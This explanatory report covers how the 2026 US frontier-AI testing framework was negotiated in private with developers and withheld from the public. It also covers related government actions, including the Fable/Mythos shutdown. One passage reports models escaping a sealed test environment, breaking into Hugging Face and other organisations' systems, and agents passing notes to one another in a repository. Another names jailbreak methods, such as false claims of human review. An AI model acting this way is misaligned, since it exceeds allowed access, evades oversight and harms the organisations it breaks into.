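# Closed-door consultation on AI security standards: how private meetings shape testing frameworks and what outsiders can check

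## The bodies, tests and rules involved

In closed-door consultation on AI security standards, government officials and the companies that build frontier models agree in private on rules for how the government will test those models. Frontier models are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what current AI can do. Some can find flaws in the software that banks and hospitals run on, and officials want to examine these models before anyone can misuse them.

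The public cannot read the rules meant to protect it. The fullest example is from the United States. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 (the June order), which directed US agencies to design a voluntary testing framework with AI developers. On 4 August officials went over the result, the August framework, with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Only companies that take part will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In the autumn the administration was still withholding key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called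 the decision not to release the framework "baffling".

### What a testing framework contains

Suppose a company has built a model called Lantern that can read a program's source code and find flaws an intruder could use.

Before anyone tests Lantern, the framework's drafters have to decide which models the framework covers. They could include every model above a certain size, only models with a certain skill, or only models that a company keeps on its own servers. This choice can matter more than any test. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the August framework leaves out open models. If Lantern were an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download, run and modify its trained parameters, a framework like that would not cover it, even though Lantern would find the same flaws.

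A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to measure what a model can do. Lantern's testers might give it 100 programs, each with one known flaw, allow an hour for each, and count how often it turns the flaw into a working attack. The score has no practical effect until someone sets a threshold, the measured level of capability at which a rule or review begins to apply. If Lantern succeeds 64 times, it goes to review under a threshold of 60 but goes on sale under a threshold of 70. The choice of programs and time limit also affects the score. Famous old flaws, which may be in Lantern's training data, would raise it, and a ten-minute limit would probably lower it.

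Testers also need access, and the kind of access changes the result. The version of Lantern that customers will use has safeguards, which are training and filters that make it refuse to attack a system. Testers who have only that version might record 10 successes, because Lantern would refuse most of the tasks. They would learn something about its refusals but very little about what it could do for a criminal who bypassed them. So the drafters must settle which version the developer hands over, for how long, on whose computers and under what duty of confidentiality. The June order provides for access of up to 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners, organisations that receive it ahead of general release.

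A score above the threshold could oblige the developer to delay the release or strengthen the safeguards, or it could lead only to a conversation. In Lantern's case, there is a good argument for giving the model first to the maintainers of the vulnerable software, so that they can repair it before attackers get the same tool.

The last decision is who will be told the result. The developer will be, and other agencies, trusted partners or allied governments may be too. A hospital that learns only that Lantern "completed government testing" cannot tell whether it scored 5 or 64, or whether anyone fixed anything afterwards.

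### Who does the testing

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than a century. It houses the government's main civilian testing body for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The name has since changed again, as the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a September 2026 order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence",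 which is probably why the name changed. CAISI remains the more familiar name.

CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also helps industry write voluntary standards and, according to NIST, represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That duty is an odd fit with testing the same companies' products. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) noted that CAISI has no permanent legal standing, and that Collin Burns lost the post of director after four days, when White House officials raised concerns about Burns's ties to Anthropic.

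The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, collects foreign communications, protects the government's most sensitive networks, and knows a great deal about how serious attackers work. Under the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director therefore both sets the standard and judges which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that this leaves no outside party with the technical knowledge to catch a mistake.

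The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and can issue binding directives to other agencies. It also helps operators of critical infrastructure. The White House listed rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among these operators. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the Executive Office of the President, coordinates cyber policy across government.

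The June order assigned the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to lead the work on frontier models and told them to consult the National Cyber Director, NIST and others. NIST, which has long written technical standards in public, therefore has an advisory role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order left unclear who would do technical work such as developing the benchmark, and with what resources.

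None of these bodies sells a frontier model, so a developer knows that a new model exists before officials do. It also knows the model's architecture, its training data and the results of its own red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points). The Congressional Research Service expected companies that join the framework to face more probing questions about these matters. Officials bring knowledge too. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* credits CAISI, its British counterpart and their partner agencies with national security expertise that nobody else has, and describes the company's own contribution as experience of building and deploying AI at scale. Microsoft has an interest in this description, since a partner has more say over a test than a company that merely undergoes one. But the description is hard to dispute, because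 testers who understand attacks but do not know how to get the best work out of Lantern will underrate it.

### Open rulemaking and closed talks

Officials have good reason to talk to developers, but the American government also has long-established ways of hearing from everyone else.

Agencies usually make binding rules through notice and comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may submit written comments by a set date. The agency must consider the comments and explain the final rule, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection. The Office of the National Cyber Director used this procedure in spring 2026, when its *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026) proposed the office's first regulations on public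 requests for its records, with a docket number and a comment deadline of 15 May. The June order came eighteen days after that deadline, and the same office took part in preparing a framework that had no docket and no comment period.

Technical standards seldom have the force of law, and their drafters follow a looser custom of publishing a text, collecting criticism and revising. In July 2024 the Commerce Department published the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance for developers on evaluating their models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024). The guidance came out of President Biden's order of October 2023, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which told NIST to aim at consensus industry standards and told agencies to consider, where feasible, the views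 of academia, civil society, labour unions and foreign allies as well as industry. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the practice of public consultation partly survived. CAISI later invited comment on the secure deployment of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

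In closed consultation, officials develop a rule or standard with invited parties, without a public draft, public comment or a published record. This is not unlawful in itself. The 1946 Act exempts general statements of policy, along with military and foreign affairs functions, and a voluntary framework may well fall outside the comment requirement. In practice, though, an outside engineer who could have pointed out that all of Lantern's 100 test programs use the same programming language never sees the list and has nowhere to send the objection.

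### From public pledges to testing agreements

Voluntary arrangements between Washington and the AI companies began fairly openly. In May 2023 the White House called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, then held another meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request. On 21 July those four companies, with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, promised in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, to guard the parameters of unreleased models against theft, and to report publicly what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The pledges were loose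 and there was no obvious way to enforce them, but they were public, so anyone could ask a company for the report it had promised.

Government testing of models before their release came a year later. On 29 August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* said the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release, work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks, and give them feedback in collaboration with the British institute. By then 16 companies had accepted the earlier commitments, and FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* described the new agreements as going deeper because officials could now review the models. But the agreements gave outsiders less information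 than the commitments did. The Congressional Research Service later observed that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer.

The third step came in the spring of 2026, when the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's new model Mythos alarmed US officials. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) linked these agreements to that alarm and to a July 2025 pledge to vet models for national security risks. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. SecureWorld concluded that every major American frontier lab now took part, though Meta is not among the five companies.

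NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI may evaluate models before and after public release and do related research. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which avoids the problem Lantern's refusals would cause. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret knowledge of real attacks and the findings may become secret too.

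By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. SecureWorld reported that earlier testing with Anthropic had exposed ways around a model's safeguards, such as falsely telling it that a human had already reviewed the request or swapping characters in the text, and that Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses. It soon became unclear how much outsiders would continue to learn about such work. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent to the White House in June, concerned reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings.

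The May announcement covers access in some detail but little else that a framework needs. It gives no benchmark or threshold, and it describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary, so a developer whose model did badly could apparently release it anyway. Four weeks later, in the June order, President Trump told the agencies to produce a benchmark and a threshold, and to keep the benchmarking classified.

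## How the American testing framework of 2026 was written, and what is known of it

White House officials had been discussing their plans with the largest developers for about a month when President Trump signed the June order. The talks continued through the summer, and almost everything outsiders know about them comes from anonymous sources. But the text of the order is in the Federal Register, so anyone can compare the anonymous accounts of the August framework with the instructions its drafters were following.

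### From the Mythos warning to the order

In April, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding vulnerabilities in computer systems, and it strictly limited the model's release. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the warning sped up the administration's work on AI security. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, treats the April announcement as the start of the process that produced the August framework.

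Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans in the week before 5 May. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release. The White House's cyber office was working on another scheme, under which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The three companies therefore knew roughly what was coming, while a White House official publicly called talk of executive orders speculation.

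Trump nearly signed an executive order on AI in May. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) report in *New AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Jenner & Block, that the administration withdrew the text after technology executives had assembled at the White House for the ceremony. *No Gate, Just Sharing*, a briefing for compliance staff by Tech Jacks Solutions, dates the withdrawal to 21 May and mentions reports, which the White House did not confirm, of lobbying calls by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, attributes the withdrawal to concern that the order could hinder American competitiveness in AI.

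Outsiders cannot tell how much the calls mattered, but they can see what changed between the May draft and the signed order. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners, while the signed order gives it up to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

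Accounts disagree about whether the May draft would have made testing compulsory. The technology news site The Next Web describes it as proposing 90 days of mandatory testing. BGR, a firm that advises companies on regulation, writes that the draft "allowed" up to 90 days, and does not list a switch from mandatory to voluntary testing among the notable changes. BGR's version is probably more accurate, because such a firm would be unlikely to overlook that switch. It is therefore uncertain whether industry turned a compulsory scheme into a voluntary one. There is better evidence that the government's maximum time with each model fell by two-thirds.

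Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June, privately and without the usual livestream.

### What Section 3 of the order requires

Section 3 of the White House's June order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified way of measuring models and a voluntary framework for dealing with the companies that build them. The two tasks are in separate clauses, with different rules about secrecy.

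Under clause (a), the agencies must "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at advanced hacking and other cyber work. They must also determine the threshold for calling a model a covered frontier model. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would stay below it, although CAISI looks for biological and chemical dangers in its own evaluations. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much a company learns about its own result. If the imaginary model Lantern solved 64 of its 100 tasks, its developer might hear only that Lantern was covered.

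The last sentence of the clause assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other defence officials. Grammatically, this refers to setting the threshold. Under clause (b), developers go to "the Federal Government", with no agency named, to find out whether a particular model meets the designation. The order is usually read as giving the NSA director both decisions. That reading is reasonable, and whoever sets the threshold will greatly influence which models pass it, but a company that wanted to dispute a designation could not be sure from the order which official had made it.

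Clause (b) requires the agencies to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other outside party. This is a little surprising, because Section 2 directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Those organisations have an obvious interest in who gets a model early and what the testers found. Officials were free to consult them, but the order did not require it, so the closed consultation that followed was consistent with its terms.

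The framework must allow developers to do three things, one of which is to ask the government whether a model "under development" is a covered frontier model. The company decides whether to ask, since Section 3 neither requires developers to report a new model nor gives officials the power to demand one.

Developers can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Press accounts, including Forlini and the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026), describe this as access up to 30 days before public release, which can be much later. Suppose Lantern's developer plans to give it to a group of banks and software maintainers on 1 October and release it publicly on 1 November. Under the order's wording, the government could have access from 1 September,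 a month before the banks. Under the press version, it could have access only from 2 October, a day after them. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access for just a weekend would still be within the terms of the order.

Access comes with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These mainly protect the developer, whose model would be valuable to a thief. The order leaves the specific terms to the framework, so outsiders cannot read them.

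Finally, developers can "collaborate" with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access. The stated aims are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. Section 3 sets no criteria for choosing partners, no limit on their number and no procedure for resolving disagreements between the company and officials. Selection is valuable because a bank with a month's early access to Lantern, for example, would have time to find and repair flaws in its own software before criminals could use the model. When the companies met officials in August, it was still unclear who the partners would be or whether any foreign government would qualify. The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and the United Kingdom did not respond.

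Under the disclaimer in clause (c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause limits only what agencies may do under Section 3. Section 5 leaves intact the powers that agencies already have by law, such as the one the Commerce Department used later in June to impose export controls on two Anthropic models. Under Section 5, the order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that felt pushed into testing could not sue for a breach of clause (c).

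Section 3 uses the word "classified" only in clause (a), to describe the benchmarking process. Clause (b) does not require the framework to be kept secret or published, and its nondisclosure requirements concern the government's access to models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that policymakers and other observers had expected to see the details. A White House official answered that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official came close to conceding that the framework, or much of it, is unclassified. If it is, the administration chose to withhold the framework when the June order did not require it to.

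### Two months of drafting

The agencies worked on the framework from early June to 1 August and left little public record of the work. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised a Wall Street Journal story in which unnamed sources described the reported halt to CAISI's publications as a pause while the agencies carried out the order. The public was therefore losing one of its few official accounts of how the government tested models while officials were deciding how that testing should be done.

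Testing began before the framework was in place. Officials worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 debuted on 9 July, after an initial release limited to approved partners. Google announced on 21 July that officials had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before launch, according to Forlini. The news site Semafor wrote in August that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. If that expectation was right, the framework mostly records practices that officials and companies had already worked out case by case.

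The companies had their own reasons to want a written framework. OpenAI and Anthropic had been frustrated by what they saw as an inconsistent approach to safety reviews, according to ChinaTechNews.com. A developer cannot easily set a release date without knowing whether its next model will need a review or how long the review will take. Even a framework with unwelcome terms would make that easier.

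It is not clear how much of the text the companies saw before the deadline. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft. On the morning of the August meeting, Semafor reported that those three and Meta had "yet to see details" of the framework. The reports could both be true if the three labs commented in July on an early or partial draft that officials then finished without showing it to them again, or if the sources had different ideas of what counts as details. The difference matters because Axios' account gives the three labs at least a small part in writing the framework, while Semafor's suggests they had none. The order's phrase "with AI developers" would fit Axios' account better.

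Senior executives also had access to the top of the government. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trump in the last week of July. BNN Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House the same week. Neither report links the visits to any particular line of the framework. The timing is suggestive, especially in Nvidia's case, because the company is a leading American developer of open-weight models, which the framework later exempted. But it does not show that Huang asked for the exemption or that officials granted it for that reason.

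By then the companies and the White House were both under pressure. In late July OpenAI disclosed that two of its leading models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions by the models between 9 and 13 July. Anthropic confirmed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems three times. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking what standards it used to evaluate models. On 29 July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed what remained open: the exact review process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether the arrangement was truly voluntary.

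### The announcement and the meeting

On Monday 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that the administration was discussing next steps with "many more" industry partners than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed that the framework was complete and that a meeting would take place the next day, but gave no details of the framework's contents.

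The meeting took place at the White House on 4 August. Reuters had reported beforehand that it would focus on how the government measures the hacking capabilities of the most advanced American models. 高 says the Office of the National Cyber Director represented the government, and Axios describes the talks as staff-level.

Reporters disagree on how many companies attended. 高 counts more than ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed the framework, and Semafor also wrote of "a handful of tech firms". There may have been more than one session. Axios refers to "meetings", and ten or more companies might have visited the White House that day while only a few sat through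 the briefing on the text. Or one of the counts may be wrong.

The named attendees are more certain. Every list includes OpenAI and Anthropic. The Daily Signal and Nolan also include Google, which Forlini does not name, and Forlini was the first to report that Microsoft was there. None of these reporters names xAI, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, though it may have been among the smaller or unnamed companies. They also mention no one from a university, hospital, bank or civil society group.

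Reports of the meeting are clearer about who attended than about what the companies were asked to do with the text. The White House had called the framework complete the day before, but Forlini wrote that the companies came to review "the current draft of the proposal" and that it was unclear whether the framework was final. Attendees raised the idea of a further event. Nolan reported that the companies agreed to the proposed arrangement, whereas Semafor describes a briefing and mentions no agreement. Some participants complained to the Daily Signal that officials gave little guidance on how the framework would work. Others replied that it was meant to evolve with the technology. These accounts suggest that the document was finished enough to meet a deadline but lacked the detail a company would need to plan around it. None of them makes clear whether any attendee left with a copy.

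Press accounts also indicate that responsibility within the government had shifted. According to 高, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were leading the work by August, and the White House had put no single department or official in charge. Of the three, the June order had given only Bessent a leading role, while Cairncross and Lutnick's department were to be consulted. Companies with questions about their models and members of Congress with questions about the programme therefore had no obvious person to ask.

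### What the framework reportedly contains

Descriptions of the framework's contents began to appear within hours, nearly all from people who had attended the meetings or heard about them. The table separates what the order establishes from what these people told reporters. One entry, on testing practice, is included because it is the closest thing to a company statement. It shows that a developer gave the government early access but does not describe the framework.

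| Item | Where it comes from | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Classified benchmarking of cyber capabilities, with a threshold set by the NSA director | White House, June order | Official text |
| Government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | White House, June order | Official text |
| Rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property | White House, June order, which requires such rules without giving their terms | Official text |
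| Early government access to Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google, as reported by Forlini | Company statement, on practice only |
| Closed models only | Axios, the Daily Signal, 高 | Unnamed sources at several outlets |
| No clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk" | Axios, Nolan | Unnamed sources at two outlets |
| Versions as close as possible to public release | Axios | Unnamed sources, describing advice to companies |
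| High-security storage and detailed access logs | Axios | Unnamed sources at one outlet |
| Limits on employees' access during the review | Axios; Nolan takes this to mean the company's own staff | Unnamed sources, plus a reporter's interpretation |
| Review by officials from several offices | Axios | Unnamed sources at one outlet |

The best-supported claim from anonymous sources is that the framework covers only closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private. Two people with knowledge of the meeting confirmed this, according to 高. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption on 5 August. Axios' sources added that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models once a developer has released them. The Daily Signal's sources said that officials were considering whether to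 include open models later. This is compatible with the other reports because it concerns a possible later change, while they describe the text as it stood on 4 August.

Section 3 of the June order covers AI models generally and separates them only by cyber capability, so the exemption must have been added during the two months of drafting. It is the clearest known case of the framework departing from the published instructions, and no one has publicly explained who proposed it or why.

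The order makes cyber capability the only test for a covered frontier model, but according to Axios' sources, the framework defines it as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. "State-of-the-art" is relative, so Lantern might meet the standard in March and fail it in September because a competitor had released something better, even though Lantern was as dangerous as before. "National security risks" could include biological weapons or espionage as well as hacking, or it could be shorthand for the NSA director's threshold. Because neither phrase is defined, officials can largely decide case by case. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told the Daily Signal that nobody has a great understanding of "what will put their model in the penalty box".

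The advice to submit near-final versions has some merit, because developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch, and a test of an early version may reveal little about the product that customers and criminals will eventually use. But the summer's incidents happened before release. Nolan recounts that OpenAI's own researchers traced the Hugging Face breach back to early May, when agents working on tests of an unreleased model began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository. A review that begins in the last month before release would come too late for an episode like that. The order refers to models "under development", so the drafters could have chosen an earlier start.

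Only Axios had sources for the storage and logging rules, but the rules are plausible. The order called for cybersecurity and insider-risk protections, and a locked-down computer and a record of everyone who opens the model are ordinary ways to provide them.

The limits on employees are harder to interpret, because Axios wrote that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models" without specifying whose employees. Nolan took the phrase to mean that a developer would have to restrict its own staff's use of the model while the government examined it. That would be a significant demand, since developers use unreleased models in their own work, and it would fill a gap in earlier governance proposals. The phrase could equally mean government employees. The order's insider-risk requirement applies to the access that developers give to the government, and a developer handing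 over its most valuable asset would want few officials to have access to it. On that reading, the rule protects the company but does not restrict the company's own use of the model. The anonymous accounts do not show which reading is correct, so it is too early to conclude that the framework controls internal use.

No account of the meeting, even from an anonymous source, describes the benchmark tasks, a numerical threshold or a list of trusted partners. The accounts also do not explain what happens when a model does badly, which is probably what matters most to anyone outside the companies.

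### After the meeting

Officials told the companies on 4 August that they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework, but that the text would stay private, according to Semafor. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why. People familiar with the matter told the Daily Signal that the reasons given for the secrecy were national security and the fact that the document was still evolving.

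If the promised event took place, the White House did not publish the text alongside it. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework. By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, had sued for it under FOIA, and a coalition was calling for publication, as The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) describes. No revised version is public either, though the drafters may well have made changes, since participants described the framework as evolving and officials were considering including open models. Anyone who obtained the August text now would therefore need to find out whether it was still in use.

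In the autumn, Trump and six AI firms signed a further agreement, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (reported on 30 September in Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It covers how the companies supervise themselves, whereas the August framework covers the government's access to their models. On 3 December, company leaders and the chairs of the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) names the six as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and gives January dates for control standards and board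 reviews.

The accord and the August framework are both voluntary, and the same administration negotiated them with many of the same companies. But the accord's signatories, main subjects and deadlines are public, so in January anyone will be able to ask whether the six companies have hired their auditors. Outsiders cannot ask a comparable question about the August framework because the White House has not said which companies take part or what they have agreed to do.

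## How a voluntary framework comes to bind

A developer can stay out of the August framework without breaking any law, because the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. But the government can still restrict the company's dealings with foreigners, stop buying its products, or label it a security risk. Once officials have used one of these powers against a developer, other developers know it could happen to them, which makes a government request hard to refuse.

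The government had used one of these powers against Anthropic before the June order. In February the Defense Department designated the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not drop contract terms limiting the use of its Claude models in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, but argues that the dispute still served as a warning to the industry. In June officials intervened in the release of models.

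### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

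A report by Amazon researchers triggered the shutdown. They had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. With their prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks also said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account, in which every model the company tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran that test in its own defence, but if the result is right, the shutdown did very little to limit what attackers could do.

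Early government access to Fable did not protect Anthropic. The company says that American officials, the British AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping it attack the model's safeguards before launch. So a developer that joins the August framework cannot assume that officials who have examined a model will leave it on the market.

In a letter described by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to "certain trusted partners" on 26 June. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, about nineteen days after the shutdown. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) counts 18 days, up to the lifting of the controls. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also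 blocked harmless coding requests more often.

Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work beside them and computing power for their tests. Some of this continued earlier work, and the company has long favoured government testing, but it now cooperates on future models under an explicit threat of renewed controls.

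### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable and Mythos were unavailable, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to release the model first to a small set of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 24 June Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's Sam Altman and wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

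OpenAI complied on 26 June by releasing a preview to around 20 companies. The government approved their participation, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Axios' account fits better with Altman's complaint, quoted by the cybersecurity news site teiss, that he dislikes "the idea of the government picking the customers".

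CAISI then carried out more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given a green light for a broad launch, and Axios reported this the next day. A White House official denied it, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. But *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had received a green light. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the general release on 9 July.

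As the official said, the June order required no permission. But OpenAI had waited thirteen days for what it called permission, and Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks. He expected the next release to be "much smoother" because OpenAI now understood the process.

The developer of Lantern, the imaginary hacking model, can use the two episodes for rough planning. Suppose officials ask it to delay general release by 13 days, as long as OpenAI's delay lasted. If it refuses, the Commerce Department shuts Lantern down for 19 days with probability p. If each lost day costs the same, refusing is cheaper on average when 19p is less than 13, or p is below about 68%. But a shutdown after launch probably costs more per day, because customers have built products on the model and some will not come back. If each of those days costs three times as much, the limit falls to 13/57,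 or about 23%. The developer also cannot know that the next shutdown would end after 19 days. So even a developer that thinks a second shutdown is unlikely may find it cheaper to wait.

### The argument that this is licensing

Critics on the right and the left call the result de facto licensing, meaning that developers need official approval in practice though no law requires it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a 26 June post from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, argues that events have proved the order to be an involuntary approval regime, and that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company has to do to get approval. From the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together did. It says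 officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it.

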